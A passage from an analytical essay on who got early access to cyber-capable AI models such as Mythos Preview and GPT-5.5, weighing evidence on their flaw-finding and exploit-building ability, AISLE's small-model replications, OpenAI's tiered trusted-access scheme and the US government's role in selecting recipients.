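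Epoch AI gives two reasons why many people had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing members received a much stronger one. Several older tests were also too easy for both models to show a difference. CX Today, for example, cites figures from the AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.5 slightly beat Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks, by 71.4% to 68.6%. But when the institute tried the stronger version on "Cooling Tower", its simulation of a multistep attack, the model finished 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model finished any.

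The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Epoch AI counted high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organizations. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The increase may reflect the model's ability, but it may also reflect more spending, since Anthropic had just promised up to $100 million in credits to pay for searching. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. A fair test would give each model the same budget and code, but Epoch AI knew of no suitable public benchmark.

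The comparison is closer to fair for curl, because its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on the code. After Mythos Preview scanned it in May, Stenberg saw "no evidence" that the model was any more advanced at finding flaws than the earlier tools, though curl is only one project.

Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, both of which save people time. VulnCheck's audit casts some doubt on the severity ratings, but it doesn't directly contradict Epoch AI, because it didn't compare Claude with older models.

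### Small models and the launch flaws

The best-known attempt to repeat Anthropic's results came from AISLE, a startup that sells its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how the company took flaws Anthropic had publicized, isolated the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. Each model got a single request and no tools.

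One flaw was in OpenBSD. Another, in the related operating system FreeBSD, was 17 years old and let an attacker take complete control of a machine over the network.

| AISLE's test | Result |
|---|---|
| Find the FreeBSD flaw | All eight models found it, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens |
| Explain the OpenBSD flaw | One of eight gave the full explanation, and one gave part of it |
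| Recognize that the repaired FreeBSD code is safe, three tries each | One of six was always right, and three were always wrong |
| Fit an attack of more than 1,000 bytes through a 304-byte opening | None found Mythos Preview's solution, though several suggested untested alternatives |

AISLE added the test on repaired code after a reader found that one of the small models still reported a flaw in it. Three of the models that found the real FreeBSD flaw every time also reported a flaw every time in the repaired code, so their success in the first test is weak evidence that they can tell flawed code from repaired code.

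The last test required more ingenuity. Mythos Preview had split its attack on FreeBSD into 15 requests, each placing a small piece in the computer's memory. Fort accepts that this kind of creative step may be what sets the model apart.

AISLE also made the flaws far easier to find by showing its models the relevant code, whereas Mythos Preview had to search whole programs. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this criticism and says that Schneier was among the experts who quoted AISLE's results. Fort acknowledges that the models did not search whole programs, but argues that a well-built system can pick out the suspicious code before a cheap model reads it. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports a second study that also reproduced much of Anthropic's analysis with small open models.

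AISLE's ordinary work is better evidence for Schneier's view. By April its system had found more than 180 confirmed vulnerabilities in over 30 projects, including all 12 fixed in one security release of the encryption library OpenSSL. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) credits the company with finding six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl. These were new flaws in complete programs. But AISLE used a range of models, some of them Anthropic's, inside a system built by security experts, which an ordinary criminal or a small hospital could not easily copy.

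Schneier seems to be partly right about finding flaws, but Anthropic was most alarmed by the model's ability to build exploits, and the evidence supports that concern. The launch could be both good publicity and a reasonable precaution.

His objection also weakens the argument that going without Mythos Preview left outsiders badly exposed. If other models find nearly the same flaws, the banks and small companies that didn't have it lost less than they feared.

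### OpenAI let defenders apply

OpenAI had a different scheme before Glasswing. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 5, 2026) announced that people doing security work could verify their identity to get a model that refused fewer requests. A more permissive level was available by invitation only.

A week after Anthropic's launch, OpenAI expanded its own trusted access scheme and published *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), which reads like a criticism of Anthropic. OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." It wanted clear, objective criteria for access and, in time, automatic checks.

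| | Glasswing | OpenAI's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Anthropic announced no open application for organizations at launch | Individuals and organizations; the most permissive level began by invitation |
| What the company checked | Unpublished vetting; security requirements from June | Identity, intended use, risk and, for the most permissive models, account security |
| How many got in | About 50 organizations in April, about 200 by June | 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces by September |

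The September figure comes from OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), which uses the scheme's new name, Daybreak. OpenAI also promised $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support over about six months, mainly for defenders with small budgets such as water utilities and community banks. OpenAI's scheme was clearly much larger, although the two counts are not quite comparable because an approved workspace is not always a whole organization.

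OpenAI's access levels differ in what the model will do. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how three versions responded to a request for an exploit for a publicly known flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused. The version for verified defenders wrote the exploit but would not run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, wrote the exploit and ran it against a live target.

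At the highest levels of access, OpenAI's selection looks more like Anthropic's. OpenAI initially released its first specialized model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. Under its current rules, individuals can apply for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, but not for Daybreak Red, and the newest specialized model requires additional approval. OpenAI also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security field, which leaves it plenty of discretion.

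The two companies were also offering different kinds of models. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than the publicly available GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview was better at building exploits than any model on sale. Opening it to thousands of applicants in April would have been riskier, so the size of OpenAI's scheme doesn't prove that Anthropic could have admitted as many people.

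It does show that a company can take applications from strangers and tell them roughly what it will check. Anthropic could have done that while still accepting only 50 organizations. It moved in this direction in October, when it replaced Glasswing with tiers that anyone eligible can apply for.

### What did the US government want?

The White House initially opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organizations to the original 50 and told the company so in late April, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials worried about misuse and feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 120 organizations without slowing the government's own use. An Anthropic spokesperson responded in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is not a constraint."

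The second worry shows that the government had a stake in the decision. The National Security Agency was reportedly using the model, so each new member could compete with it for computing time. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations, more than twice as many as in the expansion the White House had opposed. It is unclear whether officials had changed their minds.

On June 2, the day of that expansion, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) called for a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Mondaq's *New AI executive order addresses frontier models and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* explains that developers would give the government access for 30 days before a release and work with it to "select trusted partners" for early access. The order expressly created no mandatory license, but another commentary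 on Mondaq concludes that it effectively gave the government a say in who gets a model first.

Ten days later, the government used export controls to gain much more influence over who got access. When it let Mythos 5 return in late June, it decided which American organizations could have it. GDN Online's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 cleared for limited critical infrastructure use* reports that approved companies no longer needed an export license for the model, even for employees who were not American citizens, but other companies still did. Many approved companies were already Glasswing members, so officials relied at least partly on Anthropic's earlier choices.

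OpenAI came under the same pressure. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Two months earlier, OpenAI had rejected the idea of deciding centrally who may defend themselves.

The government was no more open about its criteria than Anthropic had been. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that the White House did not intend to publish the finished framework. It was unclear who would qualify as a trusted partner, or whether any foreign government would. Staff from Nvidia, a founding member of Glasswing, had taken part in the meetings.

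Government selection therefore solves only part of the problem. Voters can hold a government, unlike a company, responsible for a bad decision, but only if they know what it decided and why. Selection by the US government also doesn't help a British bank, which has even less influence in Washington than it has with a supplier that wants its business.

### Anthropic's idea of an independent body

In its launch announcement, Anthropic suggested that "an independent, third-party body" bringing together companies and public institutions might be the ideal home in the medium term for continuing these "large-scale cybersecurity projects." That could mean coordinating repairs and advice without any power over who gets a model. Anthropic did not say who would run or fund the body, and it set no date.

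When Anthropic reorganized the program in October, it kept the choice of members rather than handing it to an outside body, and it involved the US government in that choice for the least restricted tier. The common scale for rating jailbreaks is the kind of shared work Anthropic described in April, but Anthropic leads it, and the scale does not determine who gets access.

Singh also mentions a planned center where AI companies would exchange information about threats under the Department of Homeland Security's supervision. The center could take over the sharing of findings, which Glasswing left to its members' discretion. As Singh describes it, the center would not choose who gets a model either.

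An independent body choosing who got the model first would need to see the developer's test results, check applicants' security and publish its criteria. It would also need funding from someone other than the applicants. Nobody could have set that up by April 7 without delaying the launch. By June, the largest suppliers already had the model, and Anthropic was choosing which hospitals, utilities and foreign organizations would get it. The case for one company deciding quickly was weaker for those choices.
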